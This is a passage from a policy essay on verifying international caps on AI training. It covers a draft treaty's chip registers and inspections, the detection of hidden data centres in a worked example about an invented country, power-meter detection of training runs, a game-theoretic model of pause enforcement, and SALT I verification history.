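Once the chip is in Texas, the American government adds it to a register that gives the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where they exist. The government must update the register at least every 90 days. The operator then has to show what the chip is doing, and the technical body checks this continuously. Possible methods include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs. If the body cannot confirm what the chip is doing, the operator must switch it off and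 let inspectors confirm that it stays off.

If the operator wants to use the chip in a training run above 10²² FLOP, it must first show the technical body all the code and data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must be in Texas in person and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. When the chip breaks, it still counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

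Proving what a chip is doing is the least mature step. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip security features that could resist a capable state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, similarly concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The draft treaty gives members only 120 days to register their clusters. Until the on-chip features are ready, it relies on foreign inspectors on site, and would require chips to be off wherever the inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing.

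### Completeness, continuity and use

A cap on AI training holds only if inspectors can establish three things: that there are no undeclared clusters (completeness), that the record of each declared chip has no gaps in time (continuity), and what the chips have been computing (use).

A site with 10,000 H100s may lawfully use them to answer customers' questions all year. If it switched to training, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Neither a perfect inventory nor a monthly visit would reveal the switch. Under Articles IV and VII, inspectors would learn how the chips are used from advance reports of training runs and checks on the chips' work. They would keep track of the chips between visits through the rules on production, transfer and destruction in Articles V and VI, together with the continuous monitoring in Article VII.

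Completeness depends on Articles V, VI and X. The standard is demanding because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, the other 100,000 could still be used to exceed the cap within hours. Each government would have to find the clusters on its own territory, and its rivals would have to believe that it had not missed or hidden any. Large data centres are visible from space, but to find the rest inspectors would need sales records, interviews and informants, and the records are incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Members have 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to an appendix to the draft, registration of the smallest ones is expected to take until the second year,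 so the deadline looks unrealistic.

Reviewers from outside MIRI see the same weakness in other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that a control regime must cover all capacity large enough to violate the agreement. They find that most proposals focus more on keeping chips under control than on finding chips already outside it. A forum post about the paper, *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, suggests that enforcement probably fails below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps below a higher number if the owner actively hides them. A cluster just under that size could do enough training to violate the draft's ban in little more than a day. How much this matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need, which nobody knows.

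### Restrictions on research

A compute cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. If the trend continued, even home computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and don't think anyone should.

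The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. Article VIII covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Under Article IX, each country sets up an agency to explain the rules and punish violations, and the United States and China interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

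A separate paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), covers how this could be verified. Scher searched for precedents in fields such as nuclear power, chemical weapons and financial regulation, and chose 28 methods after informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, but did not test them. The methods address three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known AI company, and academics working on their own.

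Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to find secret projects. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and he suggests that a treaty could add asylum for the informant's family. For known companies, he prefers automated tools that screen code and report only possible violations. He also wants inspectors to check training runs at registered sites for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory that discovered a better algorithm could then not use it in the largest data centres without showing inspectors the code.

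Scher's estimates of what inspectors could detect are mixed. He thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is few enough to keep some track of. He guesses that criminalising the research would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. But his colleague Peter Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models each took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size, and the draft would not require anyone to declare one. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one.

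Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automated research would make it worse. A covert project now needs chips and skilled people, who may talk. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models were not obviously good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement began. Inspectors would then also have to monitor what finished models were working on, which is much more intrusive than adding up FLOP.

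### What the inspectors may take away

The draft's rules are meant to limit what a rival learns from inspections. Inspectors see training data under supervision, their access is logged, and they may not remove storage devices or data. The country requesting a challenge inspection and the country being inspected must both approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the number. Military and intelligence sites can have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

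These rules protect trade secrets and military data better than they protect locations. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing so that each can reach its own verdict. Each country's analysts would therefore get a complete register of the other's clusters, which brings back the transparency–security trade-off in full. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the costs of their plan, but they also see some benefit in exposing sites. In their commentary on Article V, they note that consolidated chips are easier to watch and to disable, and that the prospect of a disabling strike strengthens deterrence by denial.

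### When the draft permits force

A member that suspects a violation can ask the other country to explain, and that country must answer within five days. The member can then turn to the Council, which may order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII lists these as cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A treaty that limits AI training can therefore rest on a threat of attack, as MAIM does.

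The treaty would tie that threat to an agreed rule, a finding of violation and a collective decision. The draft presumes that unauthorised development that breaks the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose, so each government no longer has to estimate whether a rival's project is a bid for dominance. The accused country can answer the charge, and inspectors can visit the site before anyone attacks it. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other members promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate strike.

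However, the draft allows members to use force without the finding or the collective decision. Under Article XII, any single member may act on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Members should try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies. The consensus rule would also let the United States or China veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, and apparently a finding against itself. The procedure might restrain a strike on a smaller country, but if one of the two leading powers suspected the other, it would have to judge the evidence and act alone. That is close to MAIM, but with a clear red line and a much better list of targets.

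A country that withdraws from the treaty must give a year's notice, surrender or disable its covered clusters, and accept that it may still face attack if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention permanent off-switches, like the joint ones in the MAIM proposal, as a stronger safeguard against breakout, but leave them out of the draft treaty.

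### Objections to the intrusion and to the politics

A government could misuse a register of chips and a list of monitored researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this, but they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people at one company might control the first superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect dangerous industries closely, and that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the same comparison and argues that inspectors who work alongside staff and question them would make it extremely hard to hide a training run. But the nuclear inspectors work for the plant's own government, while some of the inspectors in the Texas example would work for China.

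The other large objection is that nobody would sign. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement. They answer that leaders who believed there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would change their minds, and that most other countries would follow the two powers. Preparation has some support, at least within the industry. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, which is far less than accepting a ban.

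Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route for governments that are not ready to sign, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint statement and begin tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate caps only after that, so for some years each side would know where the other's data centres were while neither had accepted a limit on training.

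## One country's data centres assessed for both purposes: a worked example

In this example, the defence official and the treaty official both have to assess an invented country, Tavland. Its government has declared one large data centre with 50,000 AI chips and has secretly put another 2,000 in a warehouse. Every figure for Tavland is illustrative. Both sites use the same kind of chip, which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculations use 40 per cent of that speed. Each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling.

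The declared site then trains at 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and draws 70 MW. The hidden site trains at 4 per cent of that speed, or 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and draws 2.8 MW. The table shows how long each site would take to reach various caps on a training run, and the fewest chips that could reach each cap in a year of continuous training.

| Cap (FLOP) | Declared site | Hidden site | Chips that reach it in a year | Power for those chips |
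|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 14 hours | 14.5 days | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 days | 145 days | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 58 days | 4 years | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 19 months | 40 years | 79,000 | 110 MW |

The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals to ban runs above a fixed size, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Checking the assumptions

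This example uses the speed of an H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues instead assume 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, both sites would work 2.5 times as fast, and the hidden one would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days.

The assumed 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent suits chips that are already a few years old. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's public catalogue of large AI data centres, estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW each before cooling. Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kW each. With hardware that efficient, Tavland's warehouse would need about 0.9 MW before cooling to do the same work. The 1.4 kW assumption therefore makes the hidden site look easier to find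 than one with newer chips would be.

### What the officials could see from outside

The declared site is easy to find but harder to measure. Epoch AI's analysts use satellite pictures to count the fans on a site's cooling equipment and measure their diameter. From this they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then the site's power and its compute. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to double the estimate, depending on the fan speed. From pictures alone, an analyst might put Tavland's site anywhere between 35 and 140 MW, and the number of chips between 25,000 and 100,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims much narrower margins when analysts compare the pictures with permits and hardware specifications. In the United States they can also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers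 Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, but Tavland's government may publish neither.

The warehouse would probably escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW and missed every smaller one in the sample, including one of 3.2 MW. Larger sites are easier to spot mostly because of their cooling. A 10 MW site needs large water-cooled plant or an array of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

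Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An analyst looking for a steady load of 2.8 MW would have thousands of candidates, even before counting factories and cold stores. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared cameras because the chips' heat is difficult to mask, but they add that detecting small violations may require more precise energy monitoring. A careful government could also avoid building anything by using an existing data centre. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that many already have enough power for a cluster of around 5,000 AI chips, and they recommend tracking the chips themselves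 from the factory onwards.

That works better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Tavland needs 2,000 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at 2025 prices. The 10 MW threshold is also uncertain because it is based on one analysis of public images. An intelligence agency with better sensors and informants might find smaller sites.

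### How the cap changes the result

The defence official can accept these gaps. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four months at the declared site if it has 25,000 chips, and one month if it has 100,000. Either way, it is the site to watch, and disabling it would remove 96 per cent of Tavland's AI capacity. If her government disabled it halfway through such a run, and Tavland's engineers moved a saved copy of the half-trained model to the warehouse, they would need another two years to finish training it there.

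She might still care about the warehouse because it could keep the copy that lets the project restart elsewhere, and because it could run a finished model. If she fears an intelligence recursion, the number of chips that matters is the number that automated researchers would need, which nobody knows.

For the treaty official, however, the warehouse matters because its operators could complete 25 runs a year above a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. He might know everything about the declared site, which holds 96 per cent of the chips, and still be wrong to report that Tavland was complying. Even if he found the warehouse, he would have to consider smaller clusters, since 80 chips could fit in a cupboard, draw a tenth of a megawatt and complete a run above the cap within a year.

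With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, his task looks much more like hers. The warehouse would need four years to exceed that cap. The smallest site that could do it in one year has about 7,900 chips and draws 11 MW, roughly the power level at which satellite detection begins to work. A country could avoid this detection by linking four warehouses of 2,000 chips each, which together would take about a year, or longer if slow connections delayed them. Distributed training like this is the main reason not to assume that a high cap is easy to verify.

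Better algorithms would also erode the advantage of the high cap. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the warehouse would need four years to do it. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, it would need 16 months with the algorithms of a year later, 161 days after two years and 18 days after four. To keep the model out of reach, the treaty's members would have to cut the cap to a third each year, which would shrink the smallest site worth finding from 7,900 chips to about 2,600 after one year and 880 after two.

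The defence official's margin shrinks at the same rate. After about 15 months of such progress, the warehouse could train the dangerous model within a year, and she would have to include it in her plans. She can therefore tolerate missing small sites only while dangerous projects remain large.

### What each official needs to know

The next table gives the accuracy and timing each purpose needs, assuming a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The entries are illustrative judgements using numbers from Tavland.

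| Information | Monitoring for deterrence | Verification of limits | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Exact position of the critical buildings; monthly | Address and site plan; at declaration and after any change | High |
| Power and cooling | Weak points, spares and repair times; every few months | Total draw to within a few per cent; continuously | High for the layout, low for the total |
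| Chip count | To within a factor of two; about once a year | To within about 80 chips; at least every 90 days | Low |
| Workload | Whether it is a bid for dominance; weekly, or daily in a crisis | Whether the chips are training, and the total FLOP; continuously | Moderate: shows when an attack would do most damage |
| Staff and plans | Aims, backups and key people; continuously | Interviews if the treaty limits research; yearly or on suspicion | High |
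| Undeclared sites | Any with thousands of chips or a backup; continuous search | Any with more than about 80 chips; continuous search | High: each one is a new target |

The two purposes can require very different accuracy in the chip count. Eighty chips secretly removed from the declared site could break the low cap within a year, so the official would need a count accurate to 0.16 per cent, and inspectors would have to read serial numbers. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, he could be wrong by 7,900 chips, or 16 per cent. Extra chips are also a risk. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an operator might hide them inside a declared data centre: among the others in a server room, in an area that supposedly holds none, in a secret room, or by moving them around during the visit. If Tavland's 2,000 hidden chips were in the declared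 building, they would add 4 per cent to its power use, far too little to notice from outside.

An accurate count would help an attacker very little. A plan of the cooling system would help her a great deal, but the treaty official has almost no use for one. So in principle Tavland could give the official much of what he needs without improving an attacker's chances. The exceptions are the locations of its data centres and the existence of any undeclared sites, because the official must have this information and it is also what an attacker needs most.

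Both officials want to know the data centres' workload, which satellites can't show. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, suggest checking it at a declared site with a power meter that the operator does not control. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering customers' questions don't share a rhythm. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

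At that rate, a meter that tested every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day, so they also tested a stricter rule on a whole day's readings. This rule wrongly flagged one honest run in a thousand. It still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they found, which varied the amount of work in each step. In small training experiments, an operator using this disguise needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to get the same result.

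These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, not a real one, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The low cap makes violations easier to hide. In the basic simulation, the suspect job takes 90 per cent of the workload's peak power, but an operator in Tavland could use 48,000 chips to answer questions and train on the other 2,000, which would leave a much fainter trace and still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. If the meter works, anyone with access to its readings can also see when a long run is under way, which is when sabotage would do Tavland the most harm.

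### The conflict over hardening

The two purposes conflict over how well Tavland should protect its data centre. Under MAIM's understandings against fortification, the defence official would see better network security or a move underground as a step towards a bid for dominance.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney writes that anyone who prefers a MAIM regime to an American race for superintelligence should oppose "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level on a RAND scale, which is meant to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. Without it, rivals could see more of one another's projects and cyberattacks would be more effective, so a government that wanted to stop a project would be less likely to use missiles. Anyone who prefers the race should do the opposite, by hardening data centres in advance and learning to spread training over many sites. Delaney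 doesn't choose between the two preferences.

The problem with the first list is that security against sabotage is largely the same as security against theft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, lists threats to a data centre, including tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed, and stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights can represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, and a thief can easily use them. If Tavland left its network open enough for the defence official's hackers, the network would also be open to criminals and every other intelligence service.

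A partial solution might be to protect the weights and leave the rest of the data centre exposed. IAPS considers weights unusually defensible because the files are so large, and an operator could tightly restrict outgoing data while doing little to protect the cooling controls. But governments increasingly want the cooling protected too. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuity of compute a national security priority, because American government and defence systems depend on data centres and an interruption could spread to other vital services. On that view, the weakness that makes deterrence possible endangers the country even if no rival ever exploits it.

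Strong security is much less of a problem for verifying a cap, because the treaty official's inspectors enter with permission and can count the chips however good the locks are. The official even has a reason to want strong security, because the operators of an undeclared site could use a stolen model to skip the expensive first stage of training and start improving it. Further training at the warehouse could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 35 hours.

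Strong security and a cap conflict in two cases. An underground site is harder to check from outside, so its owner would have to admit inspectors more often to give the same assurance. And a treaty that relies on force as a last resort, as the draft does, needs sites that other members can disable. A cap is fully compatible with strong security only if its members would rather punish a violation another way, such as with sanctions or by resuming their own programmes.

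### A model in which the time to respond shrinks

The last of these penalties works only if a country learns of cheating early enough to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long that remains possible. He models a planned 36-month pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower advances by its own research and by learning from the leader's published or leaked methods. This learning closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

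During a pause that both sides respect, the gap between leader and follower stays the same while compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating 12 months into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would find one in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

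Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for monitoring that keeps up. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats receives 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time. If the other country does, it resumes its own programme and both receive the racing payoff of 1.0. When the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, so complying is at least as good once *p* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

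Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32 per cent chance requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if

*w* ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

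The follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9. From then on, the drawbacks of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

Gan considers two improvements separately. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, he lowers the model's risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The pause then has 4.2 months left, which is as long as a cheating country would need to catch up. After that, the scheduled restart would come before it could do so and the game no longer applies, so month 31.8 is the end of the model's range, not a date on which cooperation fails.

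The dates depend heavily on the inputs. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9, as it does if compute doubles every three months. If the leader could expect 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from complying and cooperation would end at month 2.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied wholly on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. Doubling the cost of monitoring also rules out an agreement from the start. By contrast, doubling the time AI takes to progress from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists barely changes the dates.

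Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls his dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. His results depend just as much on the risks he chooses. In his game, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 40 per cent, but in the scenario behind his other numbers it is 80 per cent. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart it would not be credible. Cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made racing less dangerous.

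The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. If the winner is whoever reaches that level first, the follower cannot break out by cheating.

A 32 per cent chance of discovery is also a low standard, because a government that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of escaping discovery. To cut its chance of escaping to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring. Each would lose about 5.2 from that monitoring and gain 1.5.

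The general direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, but it also assumes that a secret project can use the growing stock of chips. In Tavland, the treaty official would ask how many of the new chips reach the warehouse. If inspectors can follow every chip from the factory, the warehouse stays at 2,000 chips and compute growth elsewhere does not shorten the time to respond, although better algorithms still would. If the government can divert chips to the warehouse, or switch the declared site to training before anyone notices, Gan's timeline applies.

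Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and he notes that his game leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In his model, a country can increase monitoring without making itself easier to attack. If each increase in *m* also gave the rival a better list of targets, both countries would accept less monitoring, and cooperation would end earlier than the dates he gives.

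## SALT I: two rivals agree not to obstruct each other's reconnaissance

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their nuclear weapons without sending inspectors into each other's territory. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements. The ABM Treaty, which the MAIM proposal takes as a model, restricted anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which defend against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side would check on the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and each promised not to obstruct the other's.

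The Soviet government had refused anything more intrusive. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal for a freeze, officially because verification would have required extensive on-site inspection. Sidney Graybeal, who later represented the United States in talks on compliance, gives this history in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He thought the Soviets were probably also unwilling to bargain while they were behind, and he described secrecy as an asset they expected something in return for giving up. The negotiators therefore needed limits that each side could check from outside. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to do this.

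### The rules on watching and hiding

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972) covers monitoring. Article V of the Interim Agreement has matching provisions for offensive missiles.

Article XII begins by providing that each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", consistently with international law. The treaty does not define national technical means (NTM). McDonald and Widlake (2012), in *Looking Closer and Looking Broader*, explain that the phrase meant satellite reconnaissance, which was so secret that the American government would not acknowledge it. The legal condition excluded some kinds of spying, such as flying a spy plane through Soviet airspace, but both sides tolerated satellites overhead.

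Neither party may interfere with the other's NTM while they operate lawfully. Blinding or shooting down a satellite would break this promise, but developing a weapon to do so would not. In 1975 American analysts investigated signs that the Soviets might be blinding satellites with lasers, and concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines.

The treaty also bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by NTM. This leaves each side free to keep secrets that have nothing to do with the limits. When the press accused the Soviets of encoding the signals from missile tests, the State Department replied that this would be a breach only if it impeded verification, which it had not. Graybeal thought the negotiators were wise to leave the phrase vague, because a precise list of forbidden measures would have helped the Soviets get around the ban and might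 have shown them which signals American intelligence relied on.

The ban on concealment did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. The two governments did not have to become more open than they were in 1972, but they could not start hiding things in new ways that would let them evade the limits.

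### Limits that a satellite could check

American satellites were already good enough to support such an agreement. By September 1963, analysts could distinguish objects 2.5 feet apart in pictures from the Gambit satellite. Hexagon, first launched in June 1971, could cover 370 nautical miles in one frame. According to McDonald and Widlake, Hexagon searched wide areas, and operators then pointed Gambit at anything new.

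Missiles were still hard to count because one could be stored in a shed. A silo, the underground shaft from which a missile is launched, is large and fixed in place. Graybeal says that in about 1966 American planners switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could monitor more easily.

The Interim Agreement therefore froze launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at 1,054 for the United States and roughly 1,600 for the Soviet Union. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, gives the figures for submarines. The United States kept 656 missiles on 41 submarines, and could add about 48 missiles on three more if it retired its old Titan missiles. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, but each launcher beyond 740 had to replace an older one. The notes estimate that the Soviets could have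 had 80 to 85 submarines within five years without the freeze.

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but did little to limit the missiles inside them. It barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what counted as heavy. The Americans announced their own definition on the last day of the talks, and the Soviets did not accept it. The Soviets later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile before it, and Washington had to concede that this did not violate the agreement. The agreement also did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

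The limits on missile defences covered radars as well as launchers. The original treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 launchers in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. A national defence would have needed large radars, which were slow to build and easy to see. An American intelligence officer told the senators that the radar and launching installations around Moscow were each about the size of the Capitol, and that the whole system had taken seven to nine years to complete. If either side began building a radar where the treaty prohibited it, the other would have years of warning before that radar could help defend a whole country.

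A complete ban would have been easier to verify. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, some American officials favoured one because it would have stopped testing too and made covert cheating all but impossible. Defense Department officials preferred to continue American tests and accept a greater risk of Soviet cheating. A treaty on AI would involve a similar choice, because inspectors could check that a data centre is switched off much more easily than that its work stays under a cap.

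### The Standing Consultative Commission

Satellite images were bound to show things that the images alone could not explain. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), both sides recognised this at the first session of the talks in 1969 and agreed that a permanent body would be useful. They established the SCC in December 1972. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, these delegations considered doubts about compliance, exchanged voluntary information, dealt with unintended interference with NTM and agreed on how to dismantle surplus weapons. The SCC had no inspectors and could not rule against either government.

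The Standing Consultative Commission met in private. Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, valued this because his side could ask about an ambiguous sighting without outsiders concluding that the Soviets had broken the treaty. The Americans could also raise questions in ways that did not reveal their sources.

The commission's reports sometimes corrected American intelligence estimates. A new Soviet submarine's launchers counted from the day it left for sea trials. If they took the total past 740, the Soviets had to start dismantling an equal number of older launchers and finish within four months. In 1975 American analysts expected the Soviets to report that they were six launchers above 740, but they reported 23, which the analysts checked and found correct. The Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers, so they had not broken the rule. Early in 1976 they missed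 the deadline for 41 launchers and admitted it before the Americans could raise it. They agreed to send no more replacement submarines on trials until they had caught up.

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, told the senators that the commission worked well. They had an interest in saying so, since they had run the American side of it and the Senate was considering SALT II, a further treaty that would depend on the commission. The Soviet report of 23 launchers is better evidence, because it gave the Americans a figure they had not worked out themselves and could then confirm.

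### Why both sides accepted being photographed

A satellite picture that helps a treaty official count missile silos also helps a defence official aim at them. This overlap is hard to avoid, because silos stay in place and a satellite that can count them can also help to locate them. The declassified record contains little direct evidence that American planners used the pictures for targeting. A history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, mentions that planners wanted sharper images for "target identifications", but the phrase may not refer to aiming weapons, because reconnaissance staff also call anything they photograph a target.

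Each side would have been photographed from orbit even if it had refused to sign. American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since 1960, and the Soviets had flown photographic satellites since 1962. The treaty increased each side's exposure only by ruling out concealment it might otherwise have started. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was a closed deal.

Submarines also made the exposure easier to accept. Satellites could photograph submarines in port but could not follow them under the sea, so the pictures confirmed how many a navy had without showing where to attack them on patrol. American submarines carried 656 missiles, 38 per cent of the country's total under the freeze. Not all the submarines were at sea at once, but an attack that destroyed every silo would still have left enough missiles for a devastating reply.

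This protection was weaker for silos and could diminish. Knowing a silo's exact position became more useful to an attacker as missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, and SALT I limited neither accuracy nor the number of warheads per missile. The agreements made it safer to be watched only as long as enough of each side's force could survive an attack.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* also shows that American officials disagreed about whether to accept mutual vulnerability as a principle. Officials in the State Department and the arms control agency believed that missile defences were dangerous whoever built them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American technology would eventually produce the better defence. But the Senate had approved money for the first American sites only on the vice-president's casting vote, and Congress would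 not yet pay for a large system. Laird and Packard therefore backed low limits to hold the Soviets back until it would. At one point they sought four American sites for every Soviet one. Evidence about Soviet motives is limited, so we cannot assume that the Soviet government had accepted the principle. The treaty could restrain people who did not accept mutual vulnerability, but some of them were waiting for a chance to leave it.

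### Covers over the Minuteman silos

The Soviets used the ban on concealment against the United States. Since 1962, American crews had protected Minuteman missile silos from the weather with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while they modernised and strengthened the silos. Four to twelve of these larger shelters were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

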